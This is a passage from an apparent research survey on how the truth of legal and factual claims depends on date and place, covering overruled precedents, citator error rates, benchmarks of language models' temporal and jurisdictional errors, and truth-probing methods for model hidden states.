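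The standing of a case is also separate from the truth of the claim people cite it for. The claim "A state may not ban abortion before viability" stopped being true under the federal Constitution in June 2022. Ohio's voters then amended their state constitution, which made the claim true again in Ohio from December 7, 2023. A chatbot that makes this claim to a user in Columbus in 2024 is right about the rule, but if it cites *Casey*, it is relying on an overruled case. A test set needs separate fields for the claim and its source, or it will mark this answer as wholly right or wholly wrong.

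### Was the law until a date, or was never the law

Wolf stopped being governor in 2023, which doesn't change the fact that he was governor in 2018. It is less clear whether an overruled decision was the law before it was overruled. On the declaratory theory, which the English jurist William Blackstone set out in the eighteenth century, judges find the law and do not make it, so a court that rejects an old decision declares that the decision was never the law. On the opposing view, the old rule was the law until the court changed it.

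American courts act on something close to Blackstone's view when a dispute is still open. When Randall Griffith, a Black defendant, stood trial in Kentucky in 1982, the prosecutor removed four of the five Black prospective jurors. While his case was on appeal, the Supreme Court made it easier to challenge such removals. In *Griffith v. Kentucky* (1987), the Court held that a new rule for criminal prosecutions applies to every case that is not yet final, even when the rule is a clear break with the past. It reasoned that courts don't legislate, and that it is unfair to give one defendant the benefit of a new rule while denying it to others in the same position.

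*Harper v. Virginia Department of Taxation* (1993) did the same for civil cases. Virginia taxed the pensions of retired federal employees but exempted those of retired state employees. In March 1989, the Court held in a Michigan case that states may not do this. Federal retirees in Virginia then asked for refunds of tax from 1985 to 1988. The Court ruled that once it has applied a rule of federal law to the parties before it, the rule governs all other open cases, including those about earlier events. Virginia's tax on a 1987 pension was therefore unlawful, even though it had looked lawful in 1987.

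Retroactivity has limits. A court won't normally reopen a final judgment just because the law has changed. In *Marks v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court refused to apply a harsher test for obscenity to conduct that predated the test, because the defendants had no fair warning of it. State courts may also choose to change their own state's law only for the future.

A statute, by contrast, ordinarily applies from its effective date and leaves earlier events under the old rule. Virginia's legislature responded to the Michigan ruling by repealing the tax exemption for state pensions in 1989, which changed the tax from then on but did not change a retiree's 1987 bill. Some statutes do apply retroactively. Congress passed the Lilly Ledbetter Fair Pay Act in January 2009 to undo a Supreme Court decision of May 29, 2007 on pay discrimination, and made the act effective as if enacted the day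 before that decision.

### Does the truth of an old legal claim depend on who judges it?

Retroactive overruling looks like a real case of assessment sensitivity, MacFarlane's idea that the truth of a single remark can depend on the situation of the person judging it. Suppose an accountant in Richmond said in 1987, "Virginia may tax federal pensions and exempt state ones." Call this claim q, and add a subscript to v for the date of the person judging:

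- v₁₉₈₈(q, 1987, Virginia) = 1
- v₁₉₉₄(q, 1987, Virginia) = 0

The 2018 report about Governor Wolf stays true no matter who judges it, but the accountant's claim seems to change from true to false even though its date and place stay the same.

There are at least two ways to avoid that conclusion. A follower of Blackstone would say that q was false all along and that everyone in 1988 was mistaken, so the first line above should read 0. This keeps truth independent of the judge, but it has the serious drawback of implying that a lawyer who described *Casey* as the law in 2010 was wrong because of a decision twelve years later, which no research in 2010 could have found.

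The other way is to split q into two claims. "In 1987, courts allowed this tax" was true and will stay true. "The law that courts now apply to 1987 allows this tax" was true when said in 1988 and false when said in 1994, because "now" referred to a different date each time. Neither claim changes its truth value once made. This seems to be the better account, partly because the date of judgment doesn't settle the answer by itself. After *Dobbs*, a court deciding whether to block a state's abortion law has to treat *Casey* as wrong from the start. A court asked to punish a doctor for an abortion that *Casey* protected in 2021 would have to consider the fair-warning principle from *Marks*. Both courts may sit on the same day and look back at the same year, so the difference comes from the legal question.

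A defender of assessment sensitivity could reply that the accountant meant neither of the two claims, only that "the law allows it". That reply is somewhat persuasive, but the dispute makes little practical difference to anyone grading answers, because the answer key needs a second date on either account. "Did the Constitution protect abortion in 2010?" should get one answer if the user wants to know what courts enforced at the time, and another if the user has an open lawsuit about that year.

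### Correcting the record and keeping it current

Computer scientists draw a matching distinction for changes to a stored body of beliefs. Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon argued in 1991 that revising beliefs to take in new information about an unchanged situation is a different operation, with different rules, from updating them because the situation has changed.

For example, a clerk knows that exactly one of two towns, A and B, has a curfew, and then learns that A has one. The old belief allows two possibilities: only A has a curfew, or only B does. The new information also allows two: only A has a curfew, or both towns do.

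- Revision keeps whichever of the newly allowed possibilities lie closest to the old belief taken as a whole. {A} was already among the old possibilities, so the result is {A}, and the clerk concludes that B has no curfew.
- Updating starts from each old possibility separately and makes the smallest change that fits the news. {A} stays {A}, while {B} becomes {A, B}. The result is that A has a curfew and B may have one too.

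Updating is right if A's council passed its curfew this morning, because that gives no evidence about B, but revision is right if the clerk has only found an old notice about A.

Shapiro's inauguration calls for an update, which adds a new governor and leaves the entry for 2018 alone. A prospective statute also calls for an update. A retroactive decision works more like a revision, because it changes the entry for years that have already passed. An assistant that treats the inauguration as a revision will deny that Wolf was ever governor. If an assistant in 1994 had treated a retroactive decision as an update, it would have told a Virginia retiree with an open refund claim that the 1987 tax was lawful because the rule changed only in 1989.

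Temporal databases handle both operations by storing two kinds of time, which Richard Snodgrass and Ilsoo Ahn distinguished in 1985. Valid time is the period during which a fact holds in the world, and transaction time is the period during which the database contains that version of the fact. Wolf's term has a valid time from January 2015 to January 17, 2023. If a clerk entered Shapiro's name three days late, the transaction times would show that the database was out of date for those three days. An ordinary update closes the valid time of an old fact. A revision closes the old version's transaction time but keeps that version in the database, and adds a new version that covers the same valid time. A user can then look up what the law for 1987 was according to the record of 1988 or the record of 1994.

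Citators have this delay too. In the Canadian version of KeyCite, a yellow flag sometimes means only that a treatment is new and no editor has analyzed it yet, as Thomson Reuters' *KeyCite flags and icons for cases* explains.

A full record for one point in *Casey* would look like this. It has more fields than the commercial citators display beside a case.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target case | *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, U.S. Supreme Court, June 29, 1992 |
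| Point of law | A state may not ban abortion before viability |
| Source of law | U.S. Constitution |
| Jurisdiction | All states |
| Acting case | *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, U.S. Supreme Court, June 24, 2022 |
| Power to overrule | Yes: same court, which may reject its own precedents |
| Treatment label | Overruled |
| Warning color | Red |
| Valid time, as a matter of history | June 29, 1992 to June 24, 2022 |
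| Valid time, for civil cases still open | None |
| Transaction time | From the day an editor enters the treatment, with no end date |
| Points not addressed | Doctors' free-speech objection |
| Later local change | Ohio constitution protects abortion before viability from December 7, 2023 |

### How often citators are wrong

Researchers who want labels for overruled cases usually take them from a citator, so its error rate matters. The strongest independent evidence is a 2018 comparison of Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite by Paul Hellyer, a law librarian at William & Mary. Hellyer collected 357 citing relationships (one later case citing one earlier case) that at least one of the three had labeled negative, and read the opinions to see what the later court had done. All three labeled the treatment negative in only 53 of the 357, or 15%.

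Legal Tech Monitor's *Filevine Takes on Shepard's and KeyCite* (2026) gives Hellyer's overall failure rates as 33% for Shepard's, 38% for KeyCite and 72% for BCite. A citator failed if it left out a negative relationship between cases, marked it as positive or neutral, or called it negative but described it wrongly. Labeling an overruling as "distinguished" would count as a failure, although a careful lawyer would at least see a yellow symbol and might read further.

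The individual errors are more worrying than the totals. In a 2019 review for Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, Kristina Niedringhaus reports that the sample included four cases the Supreme Court had later overruled. Every citator mislabeled at least one of them, and one citator mislabeled three. Some of these mistakes led to wrong labels on other citations. The omissions mattered less because they tended to involve unpublished opinions. Most of the problems came from editors misreading what a later court had done.

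These rates don't directly give the chance that a given case has the wrong color, because a case with five negative citations can show the right color even if the editors missed two. But the sample left out any negative treatment that all three services had missed, so the real rate of omissions may be higher. The figures are also eight years old, and the vendors disputed some findings before publication.

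Sometimes more than one label is correct. Demir and Canbaz (2026) reused Hellyer's annotations to test language models in *Validate Your Authority*. They dropped the relationships that Hellyer had marked as open to reasonable disagreement, which left 329, and found the full text of the later opinion for 239 of those. In 46 of the 239, more than one label was acceptable. Another 10 weren't negative, although a commercial citator had labeled them negative. The label "overruled" fitted only 6, while "overruling recognized by", used when the later opinion reports another court's overruling, fitted 18, three times as many.

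Kirschenfeld compared the wording of Shepard's and KeyCite in a smaller study of 116 cases with a yellow flag in KeyCite. For 31 of them, both services listed the same later case as the most negative. They described the treatment in clearly different words in 17 of those 31. Kirschenfeld read the opinions and judged Shepard's description accurate in 11 of the 17 and KeyCite's in 9. One reader's judgment of so few cases isn't enough to rank the two services, but it confirms that editors often disagree about the same passage.

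The vendors' own comparisons deserve more caution. LexisNexis' *Shepard's Signal vs. Westlaw KeyCite* (2026) compared the symbols on 1,000 cases from a single search about the admissibility of evidence. Shepard's marked 2.6% as no longer good law and KeyCite marked 2.4%. The study didn't check whether the symbols were correct or whether the two services had flagged the same cases, though LexisNexis presents the result as near-agreement. The more useful finding is that cases marked as no longer good law are rare among ordinary search results.

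### Overruled without a mention

Some cases lose their force even though no later opinion mentions them. Suppose an appeals court decided case X in 2005 using a rule from case Y, decided in 1990. In 2015 a higher court overrules Y without mentioning X. The rule in X has lost its basis, but a citator that follows only direct citations links the 2015 case to Y and not to X, so X shows no warning. Lawyers call this implied overruling. After *Dobbs*, the many lower-court rulings that had struck down state laws under *Casey*'s undue-burden test were in this position, unless a later opinion mentioned them.

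After finding that a case has been overruled, a citator needs a second step to find the cases that relied on it for the same point. A plain list of citing cases is too broad, because some cite the overruled case on another point or only to disagree. KeyCite has had a feature for this since its Westlaw Edge version. Thomson Reuters' *Quickly uncover implied overrulings with KeyCite Overruling Risk* describes software that follows a legal issue through a line of cases and puts an orange bracket beside the affected paragraphs. This is the vendor's own description, and it gives no error rate.

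Conflicting opinions are harder to detect when no chain of citations connects them, as can happen when courts decide the same question in opposite ways in 1985 and 2005. John Rizner, who led the development of a newer automated citator at the company Filevine, told Legal Tech Monitor that only a search by meaning can find such conflicts.

### What this means for a probe

Overruling an opinion doesn't change its text. Nothing in the wording of *Casey*, decided in 1992, indicates that the Supreme Court later overruled it. By the two-worlds argument, a probe on a model whose training ended in 2021 can't detect the overruling from that text, though it might detect signs that the case was vulnerable, such as a narrow majority or years of criticism.

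A model trained on data from 2023 could do better, because later documents have changed its weights. *Dobbs* produced an enormous amount of news and commentary, so *Casey* is the easiest test of whether a probe can recognize an overruled case. *Mulhall* is a fairer test, because an appeals court overruled part of it in footnote 52 of another opinion, and perhaps only a handful of later documents mention this. There may be no document stating that a case like X has lost its force. The model would then have to combine two facts that it learned separately, that X rests on Y and that Y is no longer good law.

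A useful experiment would therefore group overruled cases by how often later documents mention the overruling, and report the probe's accuracy for each group. Researchers would also have to check the labels by reading the opinions. If a citator has recorded an overruling as "distinguished", a probe that correctly flags the case will be marked wrong, and a probe trained on many such labels will learn the editors' mistakes along with the law.

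## Tests that change only the date, the place or the governing case

A simple test of whether a model's answers depend on scope is to ask it the same question twice, changing only the date or place. "In 2020, who was the governor of Pennsylvania?" and "In 2024, who was the governor of Pennsylvania?" differ only in the year, so any difference between the answers must come from the year or from chance. These tests mostly use the text a model produces, and some also use the probabilities it assigns to possible answers.

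### Changing the date

*Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues, 2025) contains the most thorough test of dates. Its dataset, TimeStress, has 2,003 facts, such as Barack Obama's presidency, that were each true for a single period of more than three years ending before 2021. The facts involve people and places with heavily visited Wikipedia pages, so the models had plenty of opportunity to learn them. Each fact was turned into a question and answer with a date in front. For example, "In 2011, who was the president of the USA? Barack Obama" is correct, but changing the year to 1998 makes it incorrect.

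The models didn't have to produce an answer. Instead, the researchers calculated how probable each model found the recorded answer o after a correct date τ⁺ and after an incorrect date τ⁻. The correct date wins the match if

P(o | question, τ⁺) > P(o | question, τ⁻).

A fact's win rate is the share of its matches that correct dates win. This is AUROC applied to the dates of a single fact, so guessing gives 50%.

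Ammar Khodja and colleagues tested 18 models from the Mistral, OpenELM, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families. The top five had average win rates of 72% to 83%, and even models with fewer than 500 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) did better than chance.

The researchers also measured how far each date lay from the period of validity:

α = (midpoint of the date − midpoint of the period) / length of the period

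Dates inside the period have an α between −0.5 and 0.5. For Tom Wolf's eight years as governor, α is about 0.7 for 2024 and about −2.6 for 1998. The probability of the answer, averaged over all facts and models, was highest inside the period and fell gradually with distance from it, but the truth value v drops from 1 to 0 on the day of the handover. The years just after a handover are therefore the hardest to tell apart from the correct ones, and stale answers are most likely to mislead someone in those years.

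Years in which a fact began or ended got a higher probability than entirely wrong years. The researchers suspect this is because texts often mention a fact with its first or last year. If so, part of the win rate reflects which years and names appear together in the training data, which is not quite the same as knowing when a term began and ended.

A stricter measure, robustness, counts a fact only if correct dates win every match. The best model on this measure, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, met it for 6% of facts, and for about 10% when the dates were whole years. Most other models stayed at or below 2%. These figures look worse than they are because each fact has on average 11 correct and 74 incorrect dates, which makes hundreds of possible matches. A model with a 99% chance of winning each of 300 independent matches would win them all only about 5% of the time.

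Among facts with a win rate of at least 95%, 28% of the incorrect dates that beat a correct one had an α above 1 or below −1, and 9% had an α of 3 or more. For Wolf, an α of −3 would mean a date in the mid-1990s. Models also had trouble applying a fact at different levels of detail, such as recognizing that something true throughout 2018 was true in May 2018. When a model had a perfect record on one kind of date (years, months or days), it lost at least one match on another kind in 38% of cases.

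A model can have a high win rate and still answer incorrectly, because each match compares one answer's probability under two dates and leaves out rival answers. Suppose a model gives "Wolf" a probability of 0.9 for 2020 and 0.6 for 2024, and gives "Shapiro" 0.3 for 2024. The correct date, 2020, wins the match, but the model will still usually name Wolf as governor in 2024.

Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues (2025), in *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs*, tested whether models change their answers when the year in a question changes. In one example, a small Mistral model correctly named Nawaz Sharif as prime minister of Pakistan in 1992, but also named him for 1970, 1995 and 2010, when he was not in office. For a larger test, they took 3,000 questions that ended with a year from a set based on the *New York Times* archive, and put them to six models, including GPT-4 and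 Llama 3.1. With the original year, the models answered 26% to 43% correctly. When the researchers moved the year by ten, the models still gave the original answer to 8% to 22% of the questions. Some of those answers may have been right for both years, since certain events recur.

The models lost 40% to 49% of their correct answers when the year was removed from the question. They still answered the rest correctly, so a correct answer to a dated question is weak evidence that the model used the date. They lost 28% to 50% when the year was replaced with a phrase such as "five years ago". The researchers calculated each phrase from the year the model gave as the current one, so errors about today's date can't fully explain this loss.

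### Which version of the law applies

In legal questions, the important date is usually when the events happened. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) describes a German tenant who objects to an eviction notice by email on February 20, 2025. The objection is valid because the law has accepted such objections in any readable text form since January 1, 2025. Before then, the tenant would have needed a signed letter.

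Legal experts accepted 312 of the 697 questions of this kind that were generated. In 115 of them, the law had changed after the cutoffs of the two models tested on them, ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. Without documents, ChatGPT-5.1 earned full marks for applying the right version of the law on 14% of these questions, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 5%. The remaining questions required an older version than the one now in force. On those that involved a single provision, ChatGPT-5.2 earned full marks for the version on 35%, Claude Opus 4.5 on 15% and DeepSeek V3.2 on 12%.

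These scores are probably lower than an ordinary user would see. The prompt told the models to rely only on the legal texts provided and to decline when they had too little information, but this condition included no legal texts. Claude Opus 4.5 declined 25 of the 113 single-provision questions about older law. More generally, scoring only the conclusion can miss outdated law, because a model can answer a yes-or-no question correctly while applying a rule that no longer exists. Many of the questions here were yes-or-no, and on those about recent amendments, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right conclusion 40% of the time but never earned full marks for its reasoning.

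Models can also apply a rule that is too new. China's Civil Code replaced several older statutes in 2021, but a court deciding a 2023 case about a 2016 guarantee may still have to apply the old law. In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from 2022 to 2024, half of which applied the old statutes and half the new code. They gave nine models the facts and the plaintiff's claims, and compared the provisions each model chose with those the court cited. All nine scored above 70% on new-law cases and below 25% on old-law cases. In 69% to 94% of the errors, depending on the model, the model cited the Civil Code where an older statute governed.

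For a rule p that exists only in the new code, v(p, 2016, China) = 0 and v(p, 2023, China) = 1. The answer is correct for a later date than the one in question, which makes it the reverse of a stale answer. A detector that looks for outdated content would miss it, and a newer source would confirm the mistake.

The models did have much of the knowledge they needed. Given the text of a provision and two statutes to choose from, they identified the right one 88% to 100% of the time. All of them scored above 80% on 16 questions about when the new code applies to earlier events. A short reminder to consider when the events happened and whether the law is retroactive raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on old-law cases from 13–15% to 47–50%, and GPT-5.4's from 24% to 42% at its highest reasoning setting. Claude Opus 4.6 stayed below 15%. *ViAdminShift* found a similar pattern with Vietnam's provinces: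 models that had learned about the reform often didn't use that knowledge until the question mentioned a date.

The Chinese test is less tightly controlled than TimeStress because its old-law and new-law cases are different disputes, which may differ in more than their dates. The test also compared the reminders on old-law cases, where any general push toward older statutes would have raised the score. A fairer check would run the same reminder on new-law cases and count how many correct answers it makes wrong.

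Two other benchmarks cover narrower skills. *LexKairos* (2026) includes a task that supplies a statute's name and a date and requires the version in force on that date. This tests knowledge of the statute separately from judgment about which events matter. The multiple-choice questions in *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) cover seven ways one legal act can affect another, including implicit repeal, in which a later act displaces an earlier one without expressly repealing it, much as a court can abrogate a precedent without naming it.

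### Changing the place

Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025), in *Place Matters*, took 100 legal problems from an online advice forum, removed the local details, and set each one in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. They asked three models from late 2024 to name and summarize a relevant law. Lawyers compared the summaries with the actual provisions and found errors in 45% of the responses for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney. All 32 responses that cited the tenancy act of New South Wales, Sydney's state, contained an error. Only 0.5% of the laws the models cited didn't exist. The study didn't record whether a wrong rule for Sydney was correct somewhere else.

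*Right Number, Wrong State?* (Feng, 2026) tested two models on the income limits for Medicaid, the American public health insurance program for people with low incomes. These limits vary by state. The test used the limits for pregnant women, infants and parents, expressed as a percentage of the federal poverty level. Each question had the form "As of July 2025, what is [the limit] in [the state]?" For each limit, only the state changed. Three limits for each of the 50 states and the District of Columbia made 153 questions. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered each question twice, with little or no reasoning and no access to documents.

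Both models were right in 48% to 68% of their responses about pregnant women and infants, but in only 21% to 28% of those about parents. The wrong answers were hard to classify. The 51 jurisdictions share only 30 to 36 different values for each limit, so a wrong number will often match another jurisdiction's limit by coincidence. Sources also report the same limit in two ways, depending on whether they include the income the program ignores, which equals 5 percentage points of the poverty level. The limits change over time as well.

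Claude's answer for parents in Oklahoma was 41%, which is Iowa's current limit but was also Oklahoma's own limit in 2018. The answer could therefore be either out-of-place or stale. Feng's rule was to check the state's own values first, including its past values and the other way of reporting them, and to attribute the number to another state only if none of these matched. An older value from the same state seems the better guess, though still a guess, because one state's seven earlier yearly editions offer fewer chances for a coincidental match than the current values of 50 other jurisdictions.

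An answer counted as a substitution only if the model gave the same number both times. The totals depended heavily on how much of each state's own record Feng ruled out first:

| Wrong answers counted as another state's value | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Any that match another state | 37 | 47 |
| Excluding the state's other reporting convention and its values in three editions of the data book | 16 | 32 |
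| Excluding its values in every edition from 2018 to 2024 as well (the main count) | 10 | 25 |
| Excluding every number in the state's rows of the data book | 8 | 15 |

The loosest count is 3 to 5 times the strictest one. Much of the excess is stale answers that happen to match another state's value. A test set for out-of-place answers therefore needs a history of values for each place, even if it isn't meant to study changes over time.

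On the main count, substitutions made up 20% of Claude's repeated errors and 40% of GPT's. For example, GPT gave New York's limit of 405% for infants in New Mexico, and Claude gave Kentucky's limit of 218% for Indiana, which matches no Indiana value since 2018. The models therefore sometimes substitute another state's value even when the question names the state. Feng also tested whether a value the model gives correctly for one state carries over into its answers about others, causing these errors, and found no significant evidence of this. Only 35 states had a unique value, so the test could easily have missed a modest effect. The study covers one program, one wording and two models, and some of the remaining substitutions may be values from before 2018, which Feng didn't check.

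### Leaving the place out, or naming three

The audit by Wang and Suresh named no country in its questions and changed only their language. Its headline figures come from prompts that demanded a single answer. With no added instructions, American-developed models still assumed Chinese institutions in 43% of responses to Chinese prompts and in fewer than 1% of responses to English ones. For Chinese-developed models, the figures were 62% and 8%. All seven models assumed Chinese institutions more often when prompted in Chinese.

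When they had to give a single answer in English, the Chinese-developed models assumed American institutions 81% of the time, compared with 70% for the American-developed models. The models seem to use the language of the question as a stand-in for the missing place, though the audit can't rule out hidden instructions from the companies that run them or small differences in translation. If a probe is trained to detect place and all its examples about China are in Chinese, it can succeed by recognizing the language instead. Testing it on English questions about Chinese law would show whether it does this.

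Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CROSSLEX*, did the opposite and put three jurisdictions into one question. In one of their examples, a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership. In China the contract may depend on a guardian's later approval, in California the minor may be able to cancel it, and in Germany it may need a parent's consent before or after the purchase. The benchmark covers 55 legal issues of this kind and has three tasks:

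- answer for one named jurisdiction
- choose the option that gives the right set of conclusions for all three
- match each jurisdiction to its conclusion from a list of candidates

The leading models were nearly perfect on the first two tasks but much weaker on the third. GPT-5.6 scored 99.6%, 98.1% and 43.7%, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 98.3%, 98.7% and 86.9%. Yang and colleagues conclude that models can recognize the right legal outcomes and still attach them to the wrong legal systems.

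The near-perfect scores on the first two tasks are partly a result of the screening. Three language models screened the questions before the legal reviewers saw them, and a question was kept only if all three agreed on the answer and the sources. Two of the three, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, are closely related to models in the test.

GPT-5.6's errors on the third task are also odd. It got all three jurisdictions right 43.7% of the time, and when it failed, it usually got all three wrong. Its accuracy on each jurisdiction alone was therefore only 47% to 51%. If it had usually swapped two jurisdictions, the third would often have stayed correct, and those figures would have been around 62%. The cause could be a problem with the answer format rather than confusion about the law. Claude's result shows that the task is feasible, but GPT-5.6's score isn't strong evidence that it mixes up Germany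 and California.

### Changing the governing case

Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, tested whether models can tell which case overruled which. They used 236 pairs of U.S. Supreme Court cases in which a majority had explicitly overruled the earlier decision. The models received the full text of the later case, with a median length of 17,607 words, and had three tasks:

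1. Name the case or cases that the later decision overruled.
2. Say whether the later case overruled the earlier one. The right answer is always "true".
3. Say whether the earlier case overruled the later one. The right answer is always "false".

"Unknown" was also allowed in the second and third tasks.

| Model | Name the overruled case | Correct order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.2% | 75.4% | 100% |
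| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 42.4% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.5% | 6.4% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.8% | 11.9% | 91.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.1% | 1.3% | 97.5% |

The last two columns have to be read together, because a program that always answered "false" would score 0% and 100%. Qwen3's results are close to that, so its 97.5% is little evidence that it can tell which case overruled the other. GPT-5's results are better evidence, because it answered "false" to the reversed order for every pair and "true" to the correct order for 178, so for those 178 its answer changed correctly when the two cases switched places. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored lower largely because it answered "unknown" for 131 pairs. GPT-5 answered "unknown" for only 3, but wrongly answered "false" for 55.

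Results were weaker for older cases. On the first task, GPT-5 named the right case for 82% of overrulings since 1954, 54% of those from 1882 to 1953, and 35% of those from 1810 to 1881. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell less, from 75% to 72% to 65%. The earliest group has only 17 pairs, so one pair changes the score by about 6 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to archaic language and a shortage of old texts in the training data. Models may also have memorized famous modern overrulings, which would let them name the case without using the opinion.

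The models also gave some chronologically impossible answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite said that *Garland v. Washington*, decided in 1914, had overruled *Miles v. Graham*, decided in 1925. Zhang and colleagues think the models failed to apply simple chronology in a complicated task, since the same models usually rejected the reversed order when asked directly. That may be right, but the paper gives only this one example, from the weakest model on the task, and no count of how often such answers occurred.

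Because the models could read the opinion, the experiment tested reading more than stored knowledge. A model that reads *Dobbs* and reports that it overruled *Casey* might still cite *Casey* as good law when a user asks about abortion without supplying documents. A test closer to that situation would leave out the opinion and ask whether *Casey* was good law in 2010 and whether it was good law in 2024. It should also include cases that remain good law, so that a model can't succeed by treating every old precedent as overruled.

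### Different causes behind the same wrong answer

When a change of date or place reliably changes a model's answer, the model's hidden states must also have changed, because the answer is computed from them. But a hidden state can encode the year 2020 and its link to Wolf without encoding that "Wolf" is wrong for 2024.

The model could have arrived at New York's 405% for New Mexico in at least two ways, both of which produce the same printed answer. It may have stored New Mexico's limit but given a better-known number instead, in which case a probe might find traces of both values and flag the conflict. Or it may never have learned New Mexico's limit and filled the gap with a number it had seen often. A probe would then have no correct value to find, although the model might still carry some sign that it lacks one.

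The reminders in Huang and colleagues' study come closer to separating these causes. A reminder that contains no legal facts can't supply missing knowledge, so the improvement shows that the models already knew enough to do better, but not that their hidden states marked the answer as wrong when there was no reminder.

One of their measurements suggests that the most obvious warning sign may be weak. For four models that they ran themselves, they calculated the entropy of the model's next-word probabilities at the points where its written reasoning mentioned a statute or the timing of the law:

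H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over every token the model could produce next. H is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many are in contention. Without a reminder, one of the Qwen3 models scored 2% on old-law cases, with an average entropy of 0.315. With the stronger of two reminders, it scored 45% and its entropy rose to 0.462. The other three models also became both more accurate and less certain. A monitor that waits for a model to seem unsure would therefore have had less to go on in the condition where the model was nearly always wrong. (These are averages for each condition. They leave open whether wrong answers were more uncertain than right ones within the same condition.)

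Repeating the question is another way to look for errors without examining the model's internals. Curran and colleagues asked each question ten times and found that the more often the most common response recurred, the less likely it was to contain an error (correlation −0.89). But Feng counted a wrong answer as a substitution only if it was identical in both attempts, so comparing the attempts would have caught none of GPT's 25 substitutions or Claude's 10. GPT gave the same answer twice on 93% of all items.

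Rewording the question helps somewhat in detecting wrong answers. Wallat and colleagues compared a model's original answer with its answers after they had moved the date, removed it, made it relative or reversed the question. For Llama 3.1, agreement between these answers predicted whether the original was correct 14.9% better than always making the same guess, on a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. This gain is modest, and the level of agreement doesn't show whether a wrong answer is stale, out of place or invented.

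## What truth probes learn from the statements they are trained on

Rewording a question gives only modest evidence that the original answer was wrong, so researchers have also looked for signs of error inside the network. Since 2022 they have built truth probes that separate true statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", from false ones, often with high accuracy. But if a probe's training statements include no claims that were true earlier or are true elsewhere, we can't use that accuracy to predict how it will treat "Tom Wolf is the governor of Pennsylvania", which was once true.

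### Three ways to build a truth probe

The most direct method is to train a classifier on labeled statements. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, fed true and false statements to a language model, recorded its hidden state at the end of each one, and trained a small neural network to predict the label. Their method, SAPLMA, passes the hidden state h through three layers of 256, 128 and 64 numbers:

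- a₁ = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)
- a₂ = ReLU(W₂a₁ + b₂)
- a₃ = ReLU(W₃a₂ + b₃)
- score = σ(w·a₃ + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Because of these extra layers, SAPLMA isn't a linear probe and has no single truth direction.

Azaria and Mitchell trained their classifier, SAPLMA, on five topics and tested it on a sixth, so it couldn't succeed by memorizing facts about the test topic. On balanced sets of true and false statements, its accuracy averaged 71% for OPT-6.7B and 83% for Llama-2-7B, both from Meta. OPT's accuracy was about 54% when it was prompted with a few labeled examples and classified the statements itself. SAPLMA's scores also didn't just reflect how probable a sentence was. OPT rated "The Earth is flat" about 18,000 times as probable as "The world is round and rotates", but SAPLMA scored the first 0.03 and the second 0.62. *LUMOS* (2026) applies the method to multiple-choice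 questions by scoring each option and choosing the highest.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used a simpler calculation called mass-mean probing. They averaged the hidden states of the true statements (μ⁺) and of the false ones (μ⁻), and took the difference as the truth direction:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, score = σ(θ·h)

Here h is measured from the average of all the statements. For new statements of the same type as the training set, the probe first multiplies h by Σ⁻¹, where Σ describes how the entries of h vary together. This corrects for other features that overlap with truth.

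In the larger Llama-2 models, a probe trained only on comparisons of numbers ("Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four") classified Spanish translations as true or false with over 95% accuracy. Marks and Tegmark also added a probe's direction to the hidden states of false translations and asked the model whether the translations were true. A direction built from city statements and their negations moved the 13-billion-parameter model's answer 85% of the way to its answer for true translations. A direction from ordinary logistic regression moved it only 33% of the way, although the two probes classified the translations about equally well.

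The third method needs no labels during training. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, turned each yes-or-no question into two texts, x⁺ with the answer "Yes" and x⁻ with "No". From each hidden state they subtracted the average for its group, so that the probe couldn't simply read off the final word. They then looked for a linear probe p that keeps this quantity small, averaged over all the questions:

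[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second is small when one of them is close to 0, which rules out answering 0.5 to everything. This is contrast-consistent search. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, it was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. (The method can't tell which end of its scale means "true", so Burns and colleagues counted whichever reading gave the higher accuracy.)

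Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to satisfy these conditions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy the conditions perfectly. If the property is f(q), which is 1 or 0 for each question q, a probe can assign p(x⁺) = f(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − f(q). The first term is then [f(q) − f(q)]² = 0, and the second is 0 because one of the two probabilities is 0. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues also added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of movie reviews. Probes trained on these texts did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and many had learned to detect the added word.

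The proof applies directly to time and place. For the question "Is Tom Wolf the governor of Pennsylvania?", truth in 2018 gives the pair (1, 0) and truth in 2024 gives (0, 1). Both pairs are consistent and confident, so they have the same loss. The proof doesn't show which property a probe will find, or whether a linear probe can express it. That depends on what is most prominent in the hidden states.

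### What the training statements leave out

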